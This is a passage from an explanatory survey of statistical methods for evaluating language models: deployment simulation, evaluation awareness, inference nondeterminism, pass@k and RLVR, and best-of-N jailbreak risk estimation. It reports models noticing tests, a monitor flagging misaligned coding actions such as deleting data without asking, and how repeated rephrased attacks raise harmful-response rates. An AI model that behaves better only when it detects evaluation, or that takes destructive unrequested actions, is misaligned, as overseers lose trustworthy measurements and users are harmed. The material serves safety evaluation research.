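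Williams and colleagues separated these two errors by rerunning GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Because the prompts matched the real ones, any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulated environment or sampling noise. They then compared this rerun with GPT-5.4's responses to conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment. Both used the same model and environment, so the comparison isolated the effect of older prompts.

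The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated responses and the software that serves users, and they say they have since fixed it. Tools are a more lasting problem, because the result of a web search or file edit depends on things outside the conversation, which may have changed.

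Slightly outdated prompts did relatively little damage, which gives some support to the view that realistic prompts are enough. But the models all belonged to one series and were released only months apart. Williams and colleagues caution that the results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

Forecasts from older and less similar prompts were less accurate. The researchers repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 that outside evaluators can use without access to a company's records. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent OpenAI traffic. Forecasts from WildChat identified the better of two models in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

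A flawed environment distorts a comparison between models less if both models face the same flaws. In a later simulation described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed the same 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff. The monitor flagged serious misaligned behavior, such as deleting data without asking, in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's. If the tasks are independent, that difference is at least 3.8 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Astra's rate of 0.063% is less certain as a forecast, because its accuracy depends on how closely the simulated tools resemble real ones and how often the monitor is wrong.

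The judges are another weak point. The ChatGPT study used the same ones before and after each release, so if a judge consistently missed some form of deception, the forecast could match the later rate exactly even though both were too low.

### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

A realistic prompt can also keep the model from recognizing a test and behaving better than usual. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own conversations and asked it to classify each as real use or an evaluation. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. For traditional tests, it did so between 98.9% and 100% of the time, largely because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

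A model that recognizes a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about oversight, such as how someone would grade or monitor the response. Such remarks appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of traditional alignment tests. The simulated and real rates were within a factor of 2.6 of each other, both for these remarks and for explicit statements about being in an alignment test.

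The later coding simulation gave a less reassuring result. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of the simulated tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several different models had produced that traffic, so differences between models may explain part of the gap. OpenAI puts more weight on another check, in which a judge saw the real and simulated versions of a task and mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. General reasoning about oversight was also almost equally common in real and simulated use. Still, the near-perfect match for GPT-5.2 in chat does not guarantee a similar match for newer models that use tools. In tasks where neither model voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so voiced suspicion does not explain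 Astra's better result.

### Harms too rare to appear

OpenAI says its simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The company therefore describes the method as a complement to stress tests, in which people or other models deliberately try to provoke failures, and says these tests are still necessary.

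Those who want claims about output distributions reply that the most serious harms may occur at rates below this floor. At a billion messages a day, a behavior with a rate just under 1 in 200,000 would still occur almost 5,000 times a day. A developer might accept that many insults or invented facts, but even one response giving detailed help with a weapon could be too many.

Random sampling can also miss a danger concentrated in very few prompts. Suppose one message in ten million asks for such help and the model complies half the time. The deployment rate is 1 in 20 million, and a random sample of traffic will probably not contain the request. Yet anyone who sends it has an even chance of getting the help on the first attempt. An evaluator who deliberately chose that prompt would discover the problem within a few responses. Choosing prompts would not help if the same deployment rate came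 from a tiny probability of the behavior on every prompt.

Williams and colleagues suggest extending the simulation to rarer behavior by sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the imbalance. This could help detect rarer failures that existing conversations can trigger. But if a new model can do things that its predecessors could not, people may not yet have sent the requests that would expose the danger, and reweighting old conversations would not reveal it.

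## The view that each answer should be reproducible

A misbehavior rate comes from counting the responses that a judge flagged. If nobody can generate those responses again, other people have to take the count on trust. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), written by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, calls reproducibility "a bedrock of scientific progress" and treats unexplained changes in a model's output as a fault that engineers can fix.

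The case for this view is strongest when something has gone wrong. Suppose a tester reports that a model gave instructions for making a weapon, but the developer sends the same prompt and gets a refusal. The tester may have sampled an unlikely response, the developer may have changed the model, or the transcript may be false. If anyone with the model, the prompt and the settings could regenerate the response, a rerun would show whether the report was true. A regulator could then hold the developer responsible for the response, and the developer's engineers could repeat the failure while they looked for its cause. They could also check that an update to their software had left every answer unchanged.

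Greedy decoding should make each answer reproducible. In practice it often doesn't because of nondeterministic inference, where the same prompt and settings give different numerical results on different runs, and so sometimes different text.

### How other people's requests change an answer

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. A model's score for the token "yes" is the sum of 1.00 and seven terms of 0.004, and its score for "no" is 1.01.

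The server processes requests that arrive at about the same time in one batch, so the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. When the batch is large, there is enough work for every processor core, and the software gives the whole sum for "yes" to one core. That core adds 0.004 to 1.00, gets 1.004 and rounds it to 1.00. The same happens with the other six small terms, so the final score is 1.00 and greedy decoding picks "no".

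When the batch is small, some cores would otherwise sit idle, so the software splits the sum between two cores. The first adds 1.00 and three small terms and again gets 1.00. The second adds the remaining four small terms and gets 0.016. The total is 1.016, which rounds to 1.02, and greedy decoding picks "yes". If these are the only two tokens, the probability of "yes" rises only from 49.75% to 50.25%. But every later token depends on the ones before it, so the two responses can be completely different from that point on.

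Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps between two and three significant decimal digits, while the 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the result is about 1.008 if the two small numbers are added first and exactly 1 otherwise. In FP32, both orders give the same result. They also show the more likely of two words changing between runs of a real model. "Know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, and "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in the other.

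### Why the usual explanation is wrong

Many people attribute irreproducible answers to concurrency. A graphics processor (GPU) performs thousands of calculations at once, and according to this explanation, it adds up the results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab quotes an example of this explanation that appears word for word in Yuan and colleagues' paper.

The lab objects that the order of finishing matters only for atomic adds, where each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it is ready. A model usually produces its next token without any atomic adds. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. But when it multiplied a single row by a matrix, and then the same row as part of a batch of 2,048, the results for that row differed.

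A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will return exactly the same answers. A user cannot arrange this, because the set includes other people's requests. But an evaluator who controls the machine can remove this variation by controlling the batches, which would not work if random timing were the cause.

### Fixing the order of addition

The lab's remedy is batch invariance, which means that a request's numerical result does not depend on the other requests processed with it. To achieve this, the lab rewrote the kernels, the small GPU programs that each carry out one operation, for three of a model's operations. Only these three needed new kernels because only they add up long lists of numbers.

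The first, normalization, rescales the numbers inside the model. Its kernel can always give each request's sum to a single core, even if other cores are idle. For matrix multiplication, the lab used one configuration for every batch size, which was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library.

Attention, which combines information from earlier tokens, is harder because a long conversation would take one core too long. Standard software splits the earlier tokens evenly into as many pieces as it needs to keep the cores busy. It might split 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 at one moment and two pieces of 500 at another. The lab instead fixes the piece size, for example at 256 tokens, which gives three pieces of 256 and one of 232. Several cores can still share the work, but the boundaries always fall in the same places.

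To test the kernels, the lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. With standard kernels, it got 80 distinct responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were the same.

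The test used one prompt and counted differences in wording, so it does not show how often the meaning changed. Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, and a judge checking for harmful content would treat them alike.

### What reproducible answers cost

In the lab's speed test, a standard server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short responses from an 8-billion-parameter model. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42, about 62% longer than the standard server. Both versions ran on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. The developers of SGLang, a similar program, soon used the kernels to add a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

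The slowdown from deterministic inference can be much greater with larger models and realistic traffic. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang on two models spread over four GPUs, and found that each token took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as with standard settings. Some of the largest slowdowns came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing.

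One deterministic request can also slow down the others in its batch. According to *LLM-42* (2026), adding one forces the whole batch onto the slower kernels and cuts the number of tokens per second by 56%. A company that wanted reproducible answers only for its safety tests would therefore do better to run those tests on separate machines.

Newer methods have removed most of the slowdown. Detent keeps the fast kernels but fixes in advance the few values that the software would otherwise choose based on the batch, and each token takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch constant, with an overhead of 5.4% to 6.9% in its tests. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to fixed shapes and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels. We can't rank the methods by these figures, which come from different models and workloads, but they make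 it hard to dismiss reproducibility as too slow.

Developers also have a reason outside evaluation to make answers reproducible. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on responses it has sampled, and small numerical differences between the sampling software and the training software can make training fail. In one run by Xin and colleagues, the model's reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 with standard software, while a run in which sampling and training matched numerically remained stable.

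A deterministic mode does not always work, however. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang by varying the batch, how the software divided up a prompt, and its reuse of earlier calculations. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. With the small model Gemma 3 4B, both programs' modes failed some comparisons of every kind. When only the batch changed, between 193 and 256 of 296 comparisons matched exactly, depending on the configuration. The comparisons covered the scores for every possible next token, so a mismatch did not necessarily change the text. Still, an evaluator should rerun some responses under different loads before describing a result as reproducible.

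### Scores that change with the hardware

Batch invariance makes answers repeatable on one system. Another laboratory may use a different type or number of GPUs, which also affects the order of addition. Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of such differences by running greedy decoding under 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes.

The largest effect was on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. On AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations in BF16 and zero in FP32. The length of its responses to the same question had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B, which writes much shorter answers, had a standard deviation of 1.92 points in accuracy.

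AIME'24 has only 30 questions, so each one is worth 3.3 points and the headline figure amounts to fewer than three questions. Even if each configuration had an independent 50% chance of answering each question correctly, the expected spread would be only about 9.1 points. Either chance inflated the result across these 12 configurations, or some configurations pushed many answers in the same direction. On the larger benchmark MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points in BF16, although the configurations produced different texts for more than 90% of the questions.

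FP32 makes rounding errors so small that they rarely flip a token, but it doubles the memory and time a model needs. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one at a time, just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of responses diverged between configurations. Unlike a batch-invariant kernel, LayerCast cannot guarantee identical text, because the order of addition still varies. However, it also works reasonably well across different hardware, which is what an outside laboratory needs to check a published result.

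Yuan and colleagues advise researchers with enough computation to draw repeated random samples rather than use greedy decoding, and to report the mean, the average length and error bars. Their data support this advice. When they averaged 64 sampled responses to each AIME'24 question, the standard deviation across six configurations was below one point for all four models, even in BF16. FP32 usually reduced it further, for example from 0.88 to 0.50 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, where it rose from 0.37 points in BF16 to 0.74 in FP32, which they attribute to the small number of questions.

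### Which tokens numerical noise moves

Comparing texts reveals only the errors that change a token. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) examined next-token probabilities instead in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, 50 times per setting alongside varying sets of other questions, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step until the texts diverged.

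Most of these probabilities hardly moved, but about 1% varied by as much as five percentage points. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied most, while those close to zero or one were almost unaffected. The pattern was similar for four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and four types of GPU, and for versions of Gemma 3 ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

Softmax explains the pattern. The noise in the logits was about the same size for likely and unlikely tokens, but a small change d in one logit changes that token's probability p by about p × (1 − p) × d. At p = 0.5 this is 0.25 × d, and at p = 0.99 it is about 0.01 × d, or 25 times less. Noise therefore has the most effect on tokens with intermediate probabilities, and long responses contain more of them. Fu and colleagues suggest that evaluators could estimate the risk of divergence from a single run by looking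 for these tokens.

The effect of batch size is less clear. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, whereas Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones. However, Fu and colleagues kept the batch size fixed and changed the other prompts in the batch, while Yuan and colleagues compared different GPU set-ups.

This noise is also present at temperature 1, so the output distribution itself shifts slightly with server load. An evaluator who samples over several days measures an average over these distributions. That average is usually appropriate for claims about users, since they also arrive at different times.

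### The case against deterministic inference

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that identical answers are the wrong goal for most purposes. They distinguish three levels of stability. Bitwise determinism means every run produces exactly the same output. Distributional reproducibility means the frequencies of different outcomes stay the same, even though individual responses vary. Semantic stability means the meaning or the result of the task stays the same, even if the wording changes. They want developers to prioritize the last two.

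An experiment in *Detent* shows how much these levels can differ. Xin and colleagues ran two models on the 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set under three loads, using greedy decoding and standard SGLang settings.

| Result across the three loads | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems whose text changed | 790 (60%) | 484 (37%) |
| Problems whose final answer changed | 33 (2.5%) | 16 (1.2%) |
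| Lowest and highest accuracy | 93.7% and 94.0% | 94.6% and 94.9% |

Bitwise determinism failed on a large share of the problems, but few final answers differed and overall accuracy hardly changed. These failures therefore matter much more for verifying a particular answer than for reporting accuracy. Other tasks may be affected more. Larsen's refusal labels, for example, changed more often than these answers did at temperature zero.

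Joshi and colleagues make four empirical claims against deterministic inference:

- It rewards models for memorizing benchmarks, because the score depends on one fixed answer to each question.
- It hides abilities that appear only when a model makes several attempts.
- It reduces many possible lines of reasoning to one, which may happen to be wrong.
- It makes models look safer than they are, because rare harmful responses do not appear.

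For the safety claim, they describe a test that uses harmful requests from public collections. It compares one greedy response with eight samples at temperature 0.7, and counts a request as a failure if any response is harmful. With eight samples, the reported failure rate rises from 6% to 32% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3% to 28% for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model. However, the caption to these results refers to "our simulations". Elsewhere, the paper describes reasoning results as simulated values and labels a plot "Placeholder". The numbers are therefore better read as an illustration than as measurements. The real samples that Angell and colleagues drew are much stronger evidence that greedy decoding misses harmful responses.

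Even if the numbers were measurements, the comparison would give the sampled model eight chances to produce a harmful response and the greedy model only one. If every response to every request had a 6% chance of being harmful, eight responses would include at least one harmful one for 39% of requests. A rise from 6% to 32% could therefore occur even if greedy responses were just as harmful, on average, as sampled ones. The reasoning comparison also gives sampling more chances, because it counts a problem as solved if any of 16 sampled attempts is correct.

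### Repeatable samples

Joshi and colleagues treat greedy decoding as the form of inference that batch-invariant kernels are meant to support. But the kernels only fix the arithmetic, and the temperature is chosen separately. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a sampled response is as repeatable as a greedy one if the random seed, model, prompt, decoding settings and arithmetic are all fixed. Qin and colleagues define deterministic inference accordingly, requiring identical outputs only when the prompt and the sampler's initial state are both the same.

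SGLang's deterministic mode does this by computing a random-looking number for each token from the seed. It adds that number to the token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. Because the numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, this procedure picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. Responses drawn with different seeds are therefore ordinary samples, and reusing a seed reproduces its sample. Xin and colleagues used Detent to replay 512 temperature-1 responses on each of three models under different batches, and every one matched bit for bit. SGLang's own mode failed their test when another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p sampling.

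An evaluator can draw 1,000 responses, recording the seed for each, calculate an upper confidence bound on the probability of the behavior, and publish the seeds. Anyone with the same system can then regenerate the flagged responses and check the judge's decisions. The evaluator should choose the seeds before seeing any responses, because someone who tried many seeds and published only the harmless ones would have a reproducible but misleading result.

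The remaining conflict is over treating one greedy answer as the result. When the arithmetic is reproducible, repeating a refusal 1,000 times adds no evidence to the first, but it can look like strong evidence and make this mistake more tempting. Joshi and colleagues accept that deterministic modes are indispensable for debugging and regression tests, but object to making them the norm for evaluation and deployment.

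A company could avoid the mismatch by serving greedy, batch-invariant answers to everyone. The probability of a given behavior on each prompt would then be zero or one, and a single test would show which. But any prompt that produced a harmful answer would do so every time, for anyone who sent it. Testers would still need many prompts, because a small change in wording could change the answer.

The same sensitivity limits what an engineer can learn about causes from an exact rerun. Suppose the engineer replays a failure, adds one warning to the prompt, and the failure disappears. The warning may have worked, or any small edit might have changed the outcome of a near tie. To tell these apart, the engineer has to run both prompts with many seeds and compare how often each fails.

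Evaluators outside the provider usually cannot rerun a test exactly. Hydari and Iqbal note that a seed does not control the hidden conditions of a hosted service, such as the batch, the numerical routines or the model version, so outsiders who want to check a provider need methods that tolerate numerical noise.

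## The view that claims should cover many attempts

On this view, a claim about a model should state how many attempts it covers, such as "with 1,000 attempts per request, an attacker gets a harmful response to 5% of these requests". The probability for one response doesn't directly give the risk over many attempts. Someone who wants a model's help with a crime needs only one harmful response and can ask again after a refusal. A company that has a model check 1,000 invoices may lose money from a single mistake.

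### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

For tasks whose answers a program can check, researchers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. If p is the chance that a single response is correct, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A stricter measure is the probability that all k responses are correct, p^k. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this second formula for the chance of completing a series of tasks without a failure.

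If p = 0.2 and k = 10, the model has an 89% chance of giving at least one correct response and about a one in ten million chance of giving ten correct responses. The strict measure is very demanding for long runs, because a model needs a success probability of about 99.99% on each task to have a 90% chance of getting 1,000 right in a row.

An evaluator who has drawn n responses, c of them correct, can estimate pass@k for any k up to n:

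estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong responses. Suppose 2 of 10 responses are correct and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five responses, and 56 of them contain neither correct one, so the estimate is 78%. Putting the observed share of 0.2 into the formula for pass@k would give 67%. That shortcut is too low on average, while the estimator with C is unbiased. The matching estimator for the strict measure is C(c, k) / C(n, k). With 8 of 10 responses correct and k = 5, it gives 22%, while the shortcut 0.8⁵ gives 33%.

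As with misbehavior, the chance of at least one success is higher when the same average success rate is spread evenly over problems, but the strict measure is lower. Two hypothetical models illustrate this.

| Model | One attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance on every problem | 80% | almost 100% | 11% |
| Always solves 80% of problems, never the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

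If training turned the first model into the second, the model would become much more dependable but unable to solve a fifth of the problems, and its score on one attempt would stay the same. Researchers disagree about whether a common training method has a similar effect.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model samples answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, a program checks the answers, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Many researchers believed that this training could lead models to discover new ways of reasoning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that it mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

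In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 similar problems it had not seen. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
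| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After 450 training steps, a single response to a new problem was almost three times as likely to be correct as before training. But with 256 attempts, the trained model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 problems than the base model. In programming and in mathematics with images, Yue and colleagues also found that the base model overtook the trained model as the number of attempts grew. Of the 30 competition problems in AIME'24, a trained version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 19, while the base model solved 23, including all of those 19.

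The base model could have solved some problems by lucky guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer to a given problem 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the base model had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and for 5 of 6 AIME problems. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

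Another possible explanation is that training makes responses less varied, which puts the trained model at a disadvantage when both models use the same temperature. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its responses were as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

Still, their summary overstates their results by saying that base models overtake trained ones on all benchmarks. In their own comparison of six training algorithms, all six trained models beat the base model on MATH500 at k = 256, scoring 96.4% to 97.4% against 96.2%. Three of the six were also very slightly ahead on the new competition problems. Trained models fall behind most clearly after long training.

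### What a falling total can hide

A total can fall even when the model learns to solve new problems, if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of old ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that standard training causes this. Such training typically samples eight responses per problem. If one of the eight is correct, p is probably around 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost 100%. Further training on the problem can barely raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on fewer kinds of solution, which may make other problems harder to solve.

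When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of the gain in pass@1 came early. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They then changed the training to concentrate on problems that the model rarely or never solved in eight attempts. On OlympiadBench (675 problems), this raised pass@1 from 28.5% to 37.1% and kept pass@256 at the base model's 78.5%, whereas a standard method had reduced it to 68.7%. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30.

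These are single training runs on one small model. They are good evidence that RLVR need not reduce success over many attempts, and weaker evidence that it adds abilities. Chen and colleagues also tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times and the trained model later solved, but some of these changes must be noise. If p, the chance of solving a problem on each attempt, has not changed and the two sets of 256 attempts contain one success between them, that success is equally likely to be in either set. Going from no successes to one is almost no evidence of a new ability. If there are five successes and p has not changed, the chance that all five fall in the later set is about 3%.

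The same caution applies to *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, in which Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained model solved 81 within 64 attempts and the base model solved 77. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what such agents can do, because the gap grew with more attempts instead of closing. But the trained model solved only five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which the training did not include, each model solved three that the other missed, so changes of this size can occur without any overall improvement.

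Small numbers also weaken a recent result on the other side. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RLVR raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, and concludes that the training does not expand what a model can do. On a 30-problem test, the drop in pass@64 would amount to one problem.

Theory can explain why the curves would cross. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that without exploration from outside, RLVR mainly reweights what the model already samples. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, treats a model as choosing among solution strategies shared across problems. Suppose one strategy solves 80% of problems and another solves the remaining 20%, and the base model uses them 70% and 30% of the time. Its pass@1 is 62% and its pass@10 is 99%. If training makes the model use the first strategy 99% of the time, pass@1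 rises to 79% and pass@10 falls to 82%.

Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that works on some problems, every gain in pass@1 makes some problem harder for the model to solve. If the hardest problems also depend on strategies with below-average success, the base model must have a higher pass@k than the trained model when k is large. This settles the question only for models that meet these conditions, although Liu writes that it settles it in general. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can shift the model toward it without making any problem harder to solve.

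The experiments of Yue, Chen, Zhai and their colleagues show that "the training improved the model" can be true at k = 1 and false at k = 256. A user who reads one answer benefits from the trained model, but a user with a program that checks answers and enough computing power for hundreds of attempts may do better with the base model. The experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they do not show what much longer training does to the largest models.

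### Models that are almost always right

For someone who needs success every time, the differences that matter are between models that rarely fail. Engineers describe such reliability by counting nines, so three nines means 99.9% and five nines means 99.999%. Over a million tasks, a model with three nines would fail about 1,000 times, and one with five nines about 10 times.

Kim, Gu and colleagues measured failure rates in this range on grade-school mathematics in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026). They turned nine word problems into templates and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. For every version, they took a majority vote over several sampled answers and counted a wrong or tied vote as a failure. On one template, with 16 answers per vote, all three models were right more than 99.9% of the time, but their failure rates differed by a factor of 2.4.

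| Model | Failure rate | Chance of no failure in 1,000 random versions |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (low reasoning effort) | 0.0254% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.0328% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0614% | 54% |

A test of ordinary size would not reveal these differences. At these rates, even the worst of the three models would average less than one failure in 1,319 problems, the size of the GSM8K test set. Kim and colleagues calculate that, for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, an evaluator needs to sample about ten million versions at random to get a standard error of a tenth of the rate.

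Kim and colleagues used patterns in the failures to reduce the number of problem versions they had to test. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In a problem about a ratio of sugar to water, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the water term was 1, and the model tended to bring in an irrelevant conversion of a cup into 16 teaspoons. The researchers started with random versions, shifted the sampling over ten rounds toward names and numbers that had appeared in failures, and corrected the final estimate for the uneven sampling. For one combination of model and template, this gave the same precision with 156 times fewer versions. For the others, the reduction was less than 18-fold, and sometimes there was none.

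The rates are for majority votes, which remove scattered errors but not consistent ones. A user who reads a single response would see more failures, and Kim and colleagues expect their method to save less work in that case.

Concentrated failures also change how to interpret a number of attempts. Asking again does little to help a user whose problem contains the troublesome fraction, and a user who never encounters it could see far longer runs of success than the average rate implies. Zhao (2026) therefore argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that evaluators should assess reliability for specified users and conditions of use, and make the case for safety separately. Evaluators who claim 1,000 successes in a row should therefore specify which 1,000 tasks the claim covers.

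### How misuse grows with the number of attempts

Differences between prompts matter just as much for misuse. The counterpart of pass@k is ASR@N, the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Angell and colleagues measured something similar directly, with 10,000 samples per request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a law for predicting ASR@N from far fewer attempts, as part of a method called SABER.

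In their set-up, an attempt includes a random rewording of the request, the model's response and the judge's verdict. Each request has its own success probability p, which is the same for every attempt. They assume that p follows a beta distribution across requests. This distribution covers values between 0 and 1, and its two parameters, a and b, let it take many shapes. Its mean is a / (a + b).

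Averaging (1 − p)^N, the chance that all N attempts on a request fail, over the beta distribution gives an exact result:

share of requests with no success = [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + N) / Γ(a + b + N)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. When N is large, the second ratio is close to N^(−a), and so

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × N^(−a)

With a = 0.4 and b = 4, the mean success probability is 0.4 / 4.4, or about 9%. The factor in front of N^(−a) is 1.69. At N = 50, N^(−0.4) is 0.209, so the law gives 1 − 1.69 × 0.209, or about 65%. The law fails at N = 1, where it gives a negative number, so the first two rows of the next table use the exact formula. The last column shows the results if every request had the same 9% success probability.

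| Attempts per request | Beta distribution with a = 0.4, b = 4 | Same probability for every request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 50 | 65% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | almost 100% |

In the beta case, 50 attempts all fail on about a third of requests, because many requests have success probabilities far below the average. An evaluator who knew only the average would expect at least one of the 50 attempts to succeed on nearly every request. The parameter a describes how many requests have probabilities close to zero. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of requests with no success by 10^(−a), which is about 0.4 here, so a smaller a makes that share shrink more slowly. Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small a means rapid growth in risk, which contradicts their formula.

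### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

To use the law, Feng and colleagues make n attempts on each request, fit a and b to the numbers of successes, and extend the observed curve:

predicted ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n / N)^a

Suppose 74% of requests have produced a harmful response after 100 attempts and the fitted a is 0.4. Ten times as many attempts should leave about 40% of the remaining 26% without one, so the predicted share after 1,000 attempts is about 90%.

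They tested this on 159 harmful requests with every combination of three automated attack methods, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true values. Predictions of ASR@1000 from 100 attempts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, based on the errors the paper lists for the 12 combinations. Its introduction gives an average of 1.25.

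A simpler method, which uses each request's observed success rate as p in 1 − (1 − p)^N, was off by 12.04 points. It assumes that a request that failed in all 100 attempts will never succeed. SABER avoids this mistake by using the whole set of requests to infer how many have a small but positive chance of success. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar beta model to tasks and also predicts results for up to 1,000 attempts.

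Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, a bias that matters for safety and that the average error does not show. The worst was 82.5% when the true value was 88.6%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this bias. The beta distribution also failed their statistical checks for two combinations and was borderline for a third.

Extrapolating further is riskier. A beta distribution implies that every request eventually produces a harmful response. If some requests are unbreakable, the curve levels off below 100%, and Feng and colleagues provide a version of the law for that case. It is hard to tell from a hundred attempts whether a request's probability is zero or 1 in 100,000. The difference has little effect on a forecast for 1,000 attempts but a very large effect on one for a million.

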